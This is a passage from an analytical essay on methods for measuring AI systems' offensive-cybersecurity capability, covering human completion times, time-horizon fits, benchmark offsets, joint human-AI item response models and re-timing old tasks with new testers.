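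Recorded human times can also be far too long. *AIRTBench* (2025) lists average human solve times for puzzles about attacking AI systems, and the longest is 2,439.9 hours. At 40 hours a week, that is more than a year of work, so the figure is probably elapsed time, including hours when the solver was not working on the puzzle. Another AIRTBench puzzle has an average human time of 41.6 hours, yet 82% of the people who tried it succeeded and several models solved it in about a minute. An evaluator who took these times literally could credit those models with time horizons of more than a working week.

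*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that METR averages only successful human attempts and that its testers had incentives to work quickly. Both make METR's times shorter than a typical person would need. For example, if one tester finishes in an hour, another in two hours and a third gives up after eight, the geometric mean of the successes is 1.4 hours. A laboratory that counted the third tester as needing at least eight hours would record at least 2.5 hours.

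If an evaluator pools benchmarks with different kinds of times, the estimated horizons fall between those that each kind would give alone. Suppose half the tasks have professional times and half have first-solve times that are a quarter as long as they should be. A system with a true 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a true 80% horizon of 15 minutes will succeed half the time on tasks with a stated time of 30 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks with a stated time of about 6.5 minutes. The pooled data therefore understate both horizons. They understate the 80% horizon proportionally more because mixing the two kinds of times makes the success curve shallower.

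### Testing for an offset

An evaluator can check for such a difference by giving each benchmark its own offset, $\delta_b$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_m(\log_2 h_m-\log_2 t-\delta_b).$$

One benchmark is the reference, with an offset of zero. In the earlier example, the benchmark with first-solve times would have an offset of 2, meaning that its tasks behave as if they took two doublings longer, or four times as long, as stated. If the fitted offsets are all close to zero, the evaluator has some evidence that the times are comparable.

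The test needs AI systems that have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose one system has horizons of 60 minutes on the reference benchmark and 15 on the other, while a second system has horizons of 120 and 30. Both give an offset of 2 doublings. If the second system had horizons of 120 and 90 minutes, its offset would be only 0.4 doublings, and no single correction would suit both systems. The systems might have different skills, or the times on one benchmark might be stretched as well as shifted.

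Even a consistent offset can have more than one cause. If a tight limit on tool calls makes every system fail long puzzles, those puzzles will seem harder than their stated human times imply. The AI results would look the same if professionals needed four times as long as stated. Only new human times on the same tasks can show which explanation is right.

The number of tasks limits how small an offset the test can detect. Suppose that tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty for AI systems with a standard deviation of three doublings. The average difficulty of 40 tasks then has a standard error of 0.47 doublings, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.67 doublings. The 95% interval for the offset covers a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, however many systems the evaluator runs, so a twofold offset between the two benchmarks' times could go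 unnoticed.

The benchmarks also need overlapping time ranges. In Lyptus's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, every CVE-Bench and CyberGym task takes more than two hours, while the longest task in the two sets of terminal commands takes 18 minutes. If systems fail most CyberGym tasks, the cause might be the tasks' length or the type of work. Cybench and NYU CTF help separate the two because they include puzzles as long as the CyberGym tasks. Without them, it would be hard to tell whether CyberGym needs an offset or the success curve bends.

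No cyber study seems to have published a fitted offset for each benchmark. The closest is a comparison in *BRIDGE* (2026), which fitted a two-parameter item response model to AI results on several benchmarks and then estimated human time from the fitted difficulty. On METR's tasks, each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times the human time. *BRIDGE* used this relationship to predict times for Cybench and plotted them against the first-solve times. The average gap between the predicted and first-solve times, in doublings, would estimate Cybench's offset relative to METR's times. Like any such offset, it would include the effects of different budgets and skills.

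The test is also useful within a single suite. AISI could fit one offset for the tasks whose completion times its experts estimated, relative to the tasks it timed. If the estimated tasks were as hard for AI systems as timed tasks twice their stated length, either the experts had underestimated the times or those tasks were unusually hard for AI systems.

### The same benchmarks with different times

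The change from Peters's times to Lyptus's shows roughly how large the differences can be. The table compares their shortest and longest times for each benchmark. The Lyptus ranges come from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the unsigned summary.

| Benchmark | Source of Peters's times | Peters | Lyptus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Some tasks completed by hand, the rest estimated | 1 s to 30 s | 5 s to 5.6 min |
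| NL2Bash | Estimated with AI help | 4 s to 4 min | 9.5 s to 18.3 min |
| InterCode-CTF | Estimated with AI help | 10 s to 10 min | 4.5 to 41.3 min |
| NYU CTF | Estimated with AI help | 2 min to 6 h | 35.4 min to 6.8 h |
| Cybench | First-solve times | 2 min to 25 h | 37.4 min to 6.3 h |

Cybench's shortest time rose almost nineteenfold, while its longest fell by three quarters. A constant factor can't do both. If the shortest and longest tasks are the same in both studies, a straight line through the two ends gives

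$$\log_2 t_{\text{Lyptus}} \approx 4.88 + 0.35\,\log_2 t_{\text{Peters}},$$

with times in minutes. The slope of 0.35 means that a puzzle with eight times another's first-solve time takes only about twice as long on Lyptus's scale. Tasks below about three hours become longer and those above it become shorter. The line is only a rough guide because it depends on two extreme tasks, and Lyptus may have used a different selection.

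GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in both studies. Peters found horizons of around 6 minutes for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, slightly shorter than the smaller o4-mini's, though he thinks the order of the three is probably due to noise. Lyptus's trend suggests a much longer horizon for o3. GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out about ten months after o3, had a horizon of 3.1 hours. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that corresponds to just under an hour for a model released when o3 was. The trend value is somewhat lower because GPT-5.3 Codex was above the trend line. The horizons in the two studies therefore seem to differ several-fold, and perhaps almost tenfold.

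Relabelling could explain most of this. Fitting the same kind of line to each benchmark converts a 6-minute task to about 31 minutes on InterCode-CTF, 55 on Cybench and 59 on NYU CTF. But Lyptus also gave its systems two million tokens per task, whereas Peters allowed at most 25 tool calls, so more generous limits probably account for part of the increase. Peters published his evaluation logs, and The Decoder reports that Lyptus's data are public. Refitting Peters's runs with Lyptus's times would show how much of the change comes from the times alone.

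The discrepancy is larger for GPT-2. Lyptus gives it a horizon of 30 seconds, according to The Decoder, while Peters's fitted trend, which doubles about every five months, would put it well under a second. Lyptus's times for terminal commands are only about two to eleven times as long as Peters's, which isn't enough to explain the gap. Peters's trend value is also below his shortest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve and is weak evidence of GPT-2's actual skill.

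### How well human time predicts AI success

Peters reports a McFadden pseudo-R² of between 0.25 and 0.40 for his curves. This measure compares the fitted curve with a forecast that gives every task the same chance of success:

$$R^2_{\text{McF}} = 1-\frac{\ln L_{\text{curve}}}{\ln L_{\text{constant}}},$$

where $L$ is the probability that each forecast assigns to the actual results. For a system that solves half the tasks, the constant forecast gives every result a probability of 0.50. A pseudo-R² of 0.25 raises this to a (geometric) average of 0.59, and one of 0.40 raises it to 0.66. Peters calls this a good fit, and by the usual standards for this measure it is. It still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one task, as the mixed results on Cybench's 9-minute puzzles show.

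*BRIDGE*'s fit on METR's tasks has an ordinary R² of 0.81, so difficulty for AI systems accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. This figure isn't comparable to Peters's, which measures how well a curve predicts individual successes and failures that depend partly on luck. *BRIDGE* first combines the results of many AI systems into one difficulty per task.

A high R² also depends on how widely the tasks range in difficulty. METR's suite runs from tasks that take a few seconds to ones that take many hours, and almost any sensible measure would rank those correctly. Halving the spread of difficulties, with the same scatter around the line, would lower an R² of 0.81 to about 0.52. Lyptus's Cybench times span only a factor of ten, so human time should predict success less well within Cybench than across all seven benchmarks.

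*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from AI results, then draws a curve for the difficulty expected at each human completion time. A band around the curve shows how much individual tasks and families of related tasks deviate from it. The paper's reference point is a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. On METR's software tasks, human time is a strong predictor of difficulty.

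However, the curve changes shape, and the paper concludes that jumps in time horizon between 2 and 30 minutes should be interpreted differently from jumps elsewhere. If difficulty rises by one logit per doubling of human time, a system that improves by one logit doubles its horizon. If difficulty rises by a quarter of a logit per doubling, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 16. A straight-line model would treat the second jump as four times as much progress as the first. Nobody has yet published such a curve for a purely cyber suite. That curve would show whether an hour-long horizon represents a steady advance on a ten-minute one.

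### The case for and against human time

The main attraction of this method is that it measures difficulty in human time. Peters and Payne argue that policymakers can understand a statement such as "current models can solve 6-minute hacking tasks half the time", and can then ask when models will solve hour-long or day-long tasks. Few people could do the same with 1.5 logits or 261 points. But the unit is easy to misread. A 6-minute horizon means that the system solves about half of the tasks that take people six minutes, not that it works for six minutes or can do any six minutes of a hacker's job. AISI also states that its 16-minute estimate for Sonnet 4.5 depends on its testing setup, its token cap and the tasks resembling its own suite, so the number can seem more general than it is when quoted without those conditions.

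The method also works without shared systems, which matters because developers retire old models. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and early versions of Gemini and Claude, but they were no longer publicly available. With well-measured human times, an evaluator could compare a result from 2025 with one from 2030 even if no system from 2025 still existed. Instead of preserving systems, evaluators would have to find equally skilled testers and give them the same instructions, tools and incentives. They would still need shared systems to check for offsets between benchmarks.

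One objection to using human completion time is that, as AISI acknowledges, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. A horizon is an average over many tasks, so these differences distort it little if they are unrelated to task length. They distort it more if long tasks require different skills from short ones, which is likely in Lyptus's suite because its short and long tasks tend to come from different benchmarks. Reporting a separate horizon for each type of task would help, though each would be estimated from fewer tasks.

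The other common objection is that most completion times for cyber tasks are estimates. Random errors in these estimates matter less than one might expect. If the true times scatter around the stated ones by a factor of four in either direction, the system in the first example keeps its 50% horizon of about 60 minutes, although its 80% horizon falls from 15 minutes to about 10. Errors in one direction don't average out, so if every stated time is half the true time, every horizon will also be half what it should be.

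Such an error still cancels out when an evaluator compares two systems on the same tasks. If Lyptus's professionals had overestimated every completion time by 50%, Opus 4.6's horizon would still be 3% longer than GPT-5.3 Codex's, but the 3.2-hour figure would fall to 2.1 hours.

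## Fitting human and AI results in one model

Time-horizon studies take each human completion time as given and fit only the AI results. A joint fit also includes the individual human attempts. Each human tester or team becomes a row in the same table as the AI systems, and the model estimates a single difficulty for each task from both groups' results.

### What human rows add

A joint fit allows a direct comparison between people and AI systems. If a group of practitioners has an average ability of 0.5 on the common scale and a system has an ability of 1.2, the system has about twice the practitioners' odds of success on any task. Human results can also place tasks that no AI system has solved on the scale, provided that some people solved them and others failed. A joint fit also doesn't require the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take.

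Takayama and Shimizu describe a 2024 model by Gor and colleagues that used the right and wrong answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems to estimate several skills for each, instead of one overall ability. No one seems to have published a model fitted to both human and AI results on offensive cyber tasks, partly because the human data are harder to use.

### Turning human attempts into rows

AI systems usually attempt every task in a set, but people may attempt only a few because each can take hours, and in competitions they choose which ones. Suppose 100 teams enter, 40 try a certain puzzle and 20 solve it. The success rate is 50% if the analyst leaves out the other 60 teams and 20% if they count as failures, a difference of 1.4 logits. The first figure is too high if weak teams avoided the puzzle, and the second is too low if some capable teams never opened it. Since AI systems don't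 choose their tasks, this error affects only the human results and can look like a real difference between people and AI.

A competition can have many inactive entrants. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a competition between human teams and AI agents in which 403 teams registered but only 158 solved anything.

A team is also not equivalent to one stronger person. Suppose four equally able people work separately, and the team succeeds if any of them does. On a task where each has a 50% chance, the team has a 94% chance, a gain of 2.7 logits. On a harder task where each has a 10% chance, the team has a 34% chance, a gain of 1.6 logits. A Rasch model requires the team's gain in logits to be the same on every task, so it is safer to treat individuals and teams as separate groups.

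### Counting success within a time limit

Human attempts produce a time as well as a success or failure. The simplest way to include them is to choose a time limit, such as eight hours, and count a task as solved only if the tester finished within it. The human results then have the same yes-or-no form as the AI results.

The time limit for human testers affects how they compare with AI. If 40% of testers solve a task within two hours and 73% within eight, the longer limit makes the task 1.4 logits easier for people. The ability of an AI system with a fixed token budget would then fall by 1.4 logits relative to theirs, even though its own results stayed the same. A comparison between people and AI therefore needs to state both the human time limit and the AI budget.

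A fixed time limit also throws away information. Under an eight-hour limit, a solution after ten minutes counts the same as one after seven hours. A tester who stops after three hours without solving the task counts as a failure under a two-hour limit, but gives no clear result under an eight-hour one.

### A joint model of accuracy and speed

van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, proposed a model that uses the times too. It gives each person an ability and a speed, and each question a difficulty and a *time intensity*, the amount of time it tends to require. An ordinary item response model describes whether person $j$ answers question $i$ correctly, and a second equation describes the time:

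$$\ln T_{ij}=\lambda_i-\tau_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the question's time intensity, $\tau_j$ is the person's speed and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is normally distributed random variation. A person whose speed is higher by 0.69 typically needs half as long. The two equations share no parameters, so the model can include AI systems' successes and failures without their times, which would be hard to compare with human times.

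A higher level of the model describes how ability relates to speed among people and how difficulty relates to time intensity among questions. In an earlier study that van der Linden cites, difficulty and time intensity correlated at 0.65. If cyber tasks showed the same correlation, knowing a task's time intensity would narrow the range of plausible difficulties by about a quarter, which would help when only a few people have tried each task.

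The same study shows why raw times can be misleading. The computer gave more able test takers harder questions, which took more time, so they spent longer on the test even though ability and speed were unrelated. Strong competition teams that choose hard puzzles could look slow for the same reason.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Not-Reached Items in Timed Tests*, extended the model to people who run out of time. They treat the time for an unfinished question as *censored*, meaning the analyst knows only that it would have exceeded the time remaining. Ignoring the censoring can bias estimates of speed and time intensity, and also of ability and difficulty if speed and ability are correlated.

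Exam questions differ from hacking puzzles in that a wrong answer ends the attempt. A player who submits a wrong flag usually keeps working, so the attempt ends with a success or without a result. One of the more general models that Guo and colleagues discuss can handle this if people who would never find the flag count as never finishing. The probabilities of the two possible outcomes are then

$$\text{solved at time }t:\; P\,f(t), \qquad \text{unsolved at time }c:\; (1-P)+P\,S(c).$$

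$P$ is the chance that the tester would eventually solve the task, $f(t)$ is the probability density of the solution time, and $S(c)$ is the chance that a successful attempt would take longer than $c$. Suppose 80% of testers would eventually solve a task, and their solution times have a median of two hours and a standard deviation of 1 in $\ln T$. After eight hours, 27% of testers have not solved it: 20% who never would and 7% who need more time. After two hours, 60% have not solved it, and two thirds of them would eventually succeed.

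This model needs more data than a fixed limit does. If few people finish a task, the results can't show whether the others were slow or would never have solved it. The model also assumes that each person works at a constant speed, which may not hold over a 24-hour competition. Guo and colleagues restrict their method to questions that people missed because time ran out. Someone who gives up after 20 minutes because a puzzle looks hopeless is probably less likely to solve it than someone who runs out of time at the same point, so the analyst should record why each person stopped.

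### The same order and spacing for both groups

Better modelling of time doesn't remove the central assumption of a joint fit, which is that the tasks have the same order and spacing of difficulty for people and AI. The average can hide a complete failure of this assumption:

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI | AI minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
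| 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two sets of difficulties have no common scale, even though the mean shift is zero and mean/sigma linking would give a slope of 1 because their spreads are equal. A person with an ability of 1 solves the three tasks 73%, 50% and 27% of the time, while a system with an ability of 1 solves them 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. Using only task 1 as an anchor would make AI look two logits weaker than people, and using only task 3 would make it look two logits stronger.

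A joint fit to these results would still produce a difficulty estimate for each task. With equal numbers of people and AI systems, all of ability 1, every estimate would be 1, and the model would wrongly predict a 50% success rate for every person and system on every task. With eight people for each system, the estimates would be about 0.25, 1 and 1.75, close to the human values. The fit would then look good for most rows but be badly wrong for the AI systems.

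A difference in spacing alone is easier to handle. If the AI difficulties were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, fitting a separate slope for each group would correct the compression. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to replace exam candidates with language models and finds that these attempts often reproduce the order of question difficulties better than the values themselves. In one example, the root-mean-square error was 1.90 for questions whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. The simulated candidates also tend to vary too little in ability, which compresses the estimated difficulties.

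Questions can have a fairly similar order of difficulty for humans and AI models. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), difficulty estimates for college algebra questions from GPT-3.5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with estimates from human answers. With GPT-4's answers, the correlation was 0.78. But algebra questions have little in common with hacking tasks, where success can depend on operating unfamiliar software for hours.

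### Testing tasks for group differences

To test for differential task functioning, the evaluator can add a term to the Rasch model that lets a task be harder for AI than for people:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_j-b_i-\delta_i g_j.$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for an AI system and 0 for a person, so $\delta_i$ is the extra difficulty for AI. The terms can't all be free, because adding 1 to every $\delta_i$ and to every AI ability leaves the predictions unchanged. The anchors are the tasks whose $\delta_i$ the evaluator fixes at zero. One way to choose them is:

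1. Fit the model with every $\delta_i$ at zero.
2. Free one task's $\delta_i$ at a time and record the improvement in fit. If twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84, the difference is significant at the 5% level.
3. Give the task with the largest significant difference its own $\delta_i$, refit, and repeat until no large differences remain.
4. Check the uncertainty for the remaining tasks. Keep those whose 95% interval for $\delta_i$ stays within a chosen tolerance, such as half a logit either way.

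The last step matters because a small sample can fail to detect a large difference. The procedure also needs a core of tasks that behave alike in both groups. In the three-task example, tasks 1 and 3 differ equally in opposite directions, and the results can't show which task, if any, should be the anchor. Fitting a separate slope for each group would show whether AI difficulties are merely compressed. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests made for people, gives two possible reasons why a task might fail the test. The task may measure the same ability less well in AI, or AI answers may not depend on that ability at all.

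### Human and AI results on 17 puzzles

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, provide a rare task-by-task comparison of people and AI. They wrote 17 new puzzles for a 24-hour university competition and gave the same puzzles to 12 AI systems (four agent programs, each paired with three Claude models). The systems had up to three attempts at each puzzle. The percentages reported for people imply that 43 teams took part. The strongest system solved 12 puzzles and would have come second.

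The table shows the 11 puzzles on which both groups had successes and failures. The last column is the logit of the AI success rate minus the logit of the human success rate.

| Puzzle | Human teams | AI systems | AI advantage (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics 2 | 33% | 42% | 0.4 |
| Forensics 3 | 12% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Cryptography 1 | 63% | 33% | −1.2 |
| Cryptography 2 | 51% | 75% | 1.1 |
| Cryptography 3 | 26% | 42% | 0.7 |
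| Reverse engineering 1 | 23% | 25% | 0.1 |
| Reverse engineering 2 | 35% | 25% | −0.5 |
| Web 1 | 9% | 8% | −0.1 |
| Web 2 | 5% | 33% | 2.3 |
| Other 2 | 40% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Other 3 | 44% | 92% | 2.6 |

The order of difficulty is similar for people and AI systems. The rank correlation is 0.87 across all 17 puzzles and 0.79 (95% interval about 0.45 to 0.93) without the three that nobody solved. The gaps in difficulty between puzzles are less similar. For people, the second web puzzle was 3.5 logits harder than the first cryptography puzzle, but the AI systems solved both equally often.

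The first cryptography puzzle is the clearest candidate for differential functioning. The AI advantage on it is 2.1 logits below the average for the other ten, or 2.8 standard errors if all teams and systems are independent. Among 11 puzzles, chance would produce at least one gap that large about 6% of the time. Even the most precisely measured puzzle has a 95% interval of about 1.3 logits either way, so none meets the half-logit tolerance. If half of each group solved a puzzle, meeting the tolerance would take about 130 human teams and 130 independent AI systems.

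The similarity in order may also be weaker evidence about people than it seems, because 41 of the 95 competitors signed up for the study and received an AI assistant that offered the same Claude models as the AI systems. Their teams may have struggled with some puzzles because the models did. Some differences between the groups come from the agent software. Tang and colleagues report that two of the four agent programs failed the web puzzles largely because they supported interactive web sessions poorly. Better software might therefore change which puzzles are suitable as anchors.

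### When few tasks behave alike

When there are only a few anchors, the comparison depends heavily on which ones are used. Linking the groups through the two reverse-engineering puzzles in the table would put the AI systems 0.2 logits behind the human teams, while using the two puzzles labelled "other" would put them 1.5 logits ahead. Each link is based on only two imprecise differences, so much of the disagreement could be due to chance.

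The remaining tasks can stay in the model with separate difficulties for people and AI. They still help rank AI systems against one another and people against one another, but they no longer help compare the two groups. If all the anchors are short cryptography puzzles, the evaluator can compare people with AI on those puzzles but has little basis for claims about general hacking ability.

If no convincing anchors remain, the evaluator can report success rates for each task without a common ability scale. Another option is to rate each task's demands with the rubrics of Zhou and colleagues, because those ratings don't depend on who attempts the task. The evaluator would still need to test whether the same demands predict success equally well for people and AI.

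### NeuroGrid

The NeuroGrid competition had far more participants. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one of its 36 challenges over 72 hours in November 2025. People supervised the AI agents, so each AI row would measure an agent together with its supervisors, and some of the AI teams' advantage may come from the supervisors.

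The comparison also depends on which teams are included. Among teams that solved at least one challenge (87 of 120 AI teams and 441 of 958 human teams), the average solve rates were 27% for AI and 16% for people, a gap of 0.66 logits. Including all active teams lowers the averages to about 20% and 7% and widens the gap to 1.1 logits.

Hack The Box reports that the ratio of AI to human solve rates rose from 2.40 on very easy challenges to 3.89 on medium ones, then fell to 2.97 on hard ones. It interprets the fall as a limit on what AI can do. However, a constant AI lead on a common scale would produce much of the rise. If AI teams were always 1.3 logits ahead, the ratio would be 1.6 on a challenge that half the human teams solved and almost 3.6 on one that 1% solved.

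The AI advantage changes much less when measured in logits. On very easy challenges, the solve rates of 42.6% for AI and 19.1% for humans are 1.1 logits apart, and on easy ones, 20.1% and 5.9% are 1.4 apart. For the two harder tiers, Hack The Box gives only the ratios between solve rates, which imply gaps of roughly 1.4 and 1.1 logits or slightly more. These figures are consistent with the tiers being spaced similarly for both groups, although a tier's average can hide large differences between its challenges.

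Three of the challenges were not solved by any AI team, while the best human team solved all 36. This may or may not be evidence of differential functioning, depending on how many human teams solved those three. If AI teams were generally 1.3 logits ahead and 1% of human teams solved a challenge, the chance that all 120 AI teams would fail it is about 1%. If only two human teams solved it, the chance is about 40%.

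A clearer warning is that the average ratio varied by subject, from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. If most solve rates were low, these ratios correspond to AI advantages of about 0.5 and 1.6 logits. NeuroGrid's AI teams had their smallest advantage in forensics, whereas Tang and colleagues found forensics comparatively easy for AI. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a subject that provides good anchors in one competition will do so in another.

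Accounts differ on whether AI or human teams were faster. Hack The Box reports that, by median solve time per challenge, AI teams were 43% faster than human teams overall. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as marginally slower on average. Solve times also leave out every team that failed, and a larger share of human teams failed. A model that treats those teams' times as censored would include them.

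### RAND's human and AI tests

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 157 people were given cyber challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half the participants had access to AI models. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI access, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

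RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent program, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had eight hours. People intervened only minimally, to deal with unresponsive processes.

Since the agents never failed, their results give only a lower limit on the gap between them and the human participants, and can't show whether the challenges have the same order of difficulty for AI as for people. RAND also found that one model benefited from progress another model had left on the target system, so those two attempts were not independent.

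The human half of the data is more useful. Random assignment means the groups with and without AI should have the same average skill, so a joint fit could estimate the effect of AI access in logits. Few people finished, so results on the individual questions within each chain would help. Running weaker AI models on the same challenges could supply the missing mix of successes and failures.

### Which results could support a joint fit

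| Data | Results for people and AI by task | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Success rates for all 17 puzzles | Few systems, all using Claude models that many competitors also used |
| Hack The Box | Averages by tier and subject only | AI teams had human supervisors |
| RAND | None in the published summaries | Agents solved everything |
| *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* | Totals for each agent | Four of seven agents solved 19 of 20 challenges |
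| *AIRTBench* | Human times and AI success rates | Some human times are implausibly long |

AIRTBench's longest human times probably measure elapsed time, not working time. Without the working times and the number of people who gave up, a joint model can't distinguish puzzles that people found extremely hard from puzzles they left unfinished for weeks.

The competition results come closest to supporting a joint fit. If every participant attempts every task, a Rasch fit needs only the number of tasks each participant solved and the number of participants in each group who solved each task. Tang and colleagues publish both counts for the AI systems, but for all the human teams they publish only how many solved each task. Hack The Box must have calculated solve rates for each challenge, because its published ratios are averages over challenges. A full table of teams and challenges, with unattempted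 challenges marked, would also let an evaluator test whether the same difficulties fit both groups.

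## Timing old tasks again with new human testers

Human completion times can connect old and new benchmarks only if an hour of human work represents the same difficulty in both. Some of Cybench's first-solve times date from a 2022 competition, and a team that first saw those puzzles in 2026 might be much faster. Evaluators can measure any change by *re-baselining* old tasks, which means timing new testers on them.

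The new times might differ from the old ones for several reasons. Newer tools automate steps that people did by hand in 2022. Published solutions can help human testers as well as AI models, and testers may also get help from AI. Finally, the new testers may be different kinds of people from the original ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in code that the staff maintained.

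If new testers complete the tasks twice as fast as the old ones, a system's time horizon halves, so a change in testers can look like a change in the AI's ability.

### Faster solving on picoCTF

Human results changed a great deal on picoCTF, a student hacking competition run by Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median first-solve time for hard puzzles fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The average solve rate on hard puzzles across all teams rose from between 5% and 7% to over 18%, an increase of about 1.2 logits. The top fifty teams all solved every puzzle, so their results differed only in speed.

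The white paper dates the start of the shift to 2023, and the share of hard solves made within the first 24 hours did rise from then on. But the largest change came in 2026. Teams ranked 6th to 50th solved 79% of the hard puzzles in 2023, 88% in 2024, 81% in 2025 and 100% in 2026.

Kearns and colleagues consider AI assistance the most plausible main cause. The platform doesn't record whether players use it, but there is some indirect evidence that they do. In 2026 the logs showed wrong flags arriving faster than anyone could submit them by hand, and some players told CyLab that their agents had submitted fake flags found online.

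The white paper also considers three other explanations: leaked flags, easier puzzles and stronger entrants. Its case against leaks is convincing, because the fast solves began as soon as the competition opened, on new puzzles. The evidence that the puzzles were no easier is weaker, because it rests on the organisers' judgement, and they report no results from repeated puzzles that could serve as anchors.

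Stronger entrants could explain why newcomers did better than before while returning players improved less, although Kearns and colleagues cite this pattern as evidence against that explanation. Of the players whose second competition came before AI tools were widespread, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those whose second competition came after 2023. But a percentile rank depends on everyone else's results, so the arrival of many strong newcomers would produce the same pattern. The white paper says that returning players also improved less on hard puzzles, but gives no figures.

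The competition shrank from 14 days to 10 in 2025, which may have encouraged teams to work faster. This can't explain the difference between 2025 and 2026, because the competition lasted 10 days in both years.

Even if AI caused the whole drop from 40 minutes to 5, people with AI may not be eight times as fast on a single puzzle. The clock starts when the competition opens, so if a team works on one puzzle at a time, its recorded times for later puzzles include the time it spent on earlier ones. If ten puzzles take five minutes each, that team's median solve time is about 27 minutes, while a team that runs an agent on every puzzle at once could solve them all in five minutes.

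The effect is the same either way for an evaluator who uses first-solve times as labels. Puzzles as hard as those of 2025 would have labels one eighth as long in 2026, so a system's time horizon would appear to halve three times. This would hide about 17 months of AI progress at the doubling time of 5.7 months that The Decoder reports from Lyptus's study.

### Giving the same testers old and new tasks

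Researchers can tell a change in testers from a change in tasks only if some of the new testers work on both old and new tasks. The table shows typical times in a simple example.

| Testers | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 group | 60 minutes | not timed |
| 2026 group | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

The new tasks take the 2026 group twice as long as the old ones, so they would probably have taken the 2022 group two hours. If the 2026 group had worked only on the new tasks, the tasks in both sets would seem to take one hour. Timing the old tasks again is the anchor-task method with people in place of AI systems.

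The calculation assumes that the 2026 group is twice as fast on every task, which evaluators can check by comparing each task's old and new times. If times have halved on published puzzles but not on private ones, the likely cause is that solutions to the published puzzles are available. If times have halved on both, the testers or their tools have probably changed. Giving a random half of the new testers the 2022 versions of the tools would help separate those two causes.

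If the same people have timed enough tasks from both sets, an evaluator can fit the AI results using only their times. The evaluator then needs the old times only for old tasks that nobody has timed again.

### A protocol for re-baselining

1. Choose old tasks from across the difficulty range, not just the longest. A task may have a long recorded time partly because its tester happened to be slow, and a second tester will then tend to be faster. Suppose true task lengths vary around an average of one hour with a standard deviation of two doublings, and individual times vary around the true length by one doubling. A task with a single recorded time of 16 hours then has an expected true length of about 9 hours.
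2. Fix the tools, instructions, internet access and rules on AI. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that testers spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so even new wording could change the results. They recorded testers' screens to prevent cheating and excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools.
3. Screen for prior exposure. Before assigning a task, ask which competitions and training platforms the tester has used. Afterwards, ask whether the task was familiar. Decide in advance which answers will exclude an attempt, so that nobody can drop results for being inconveniently fast.
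4. Define expertise by tests, not job titles. If every recruit in every round takes the same short private test, evaluators can set a minimum score and see whether the recruits have become stronger.
5. Assign tasks at random within each speciality, with old and new tasks mixed together. Matching tasks to each tester's skills, as Lyptus Research advertised, makes success more likely, but it also shortens the times, and a later round may match people more or less closely.
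6. Pay for long attempts. Kwa and colleagues' payment scheme encouraged testers to guess or give up early so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Although the scheme paid for up to eight hours per task, the testers' own 50% time horizon was only about 1.5 hours. An hourly wage with a bonus for success would reduce this problem, provided that it stays comparable between rounds.
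7. Record every failure, including how long the tester worked and why the attempt ended.

Testers' motivation can greatly affect comparisons between people and AI. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Claude's results with those of METR's human testers. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes.

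### Including the attempts that failed

Averaging only successful attempts, as METR does, underestimates how long tasks take. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successes from about 460 attempts, and on longer tasks the success rate was often below 50%. They excluded failures partly because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or interruptions.

The next table shows the size of the bias when testers stop after eight hours. It assumes that everyone would eventually finish and that individual times vary around the median with a standard deviation of one doubling.

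| True median time | Testers who finish within eight hours | Geometric mean of successful times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 84% | 3.3 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 16% | 5.6 hours |

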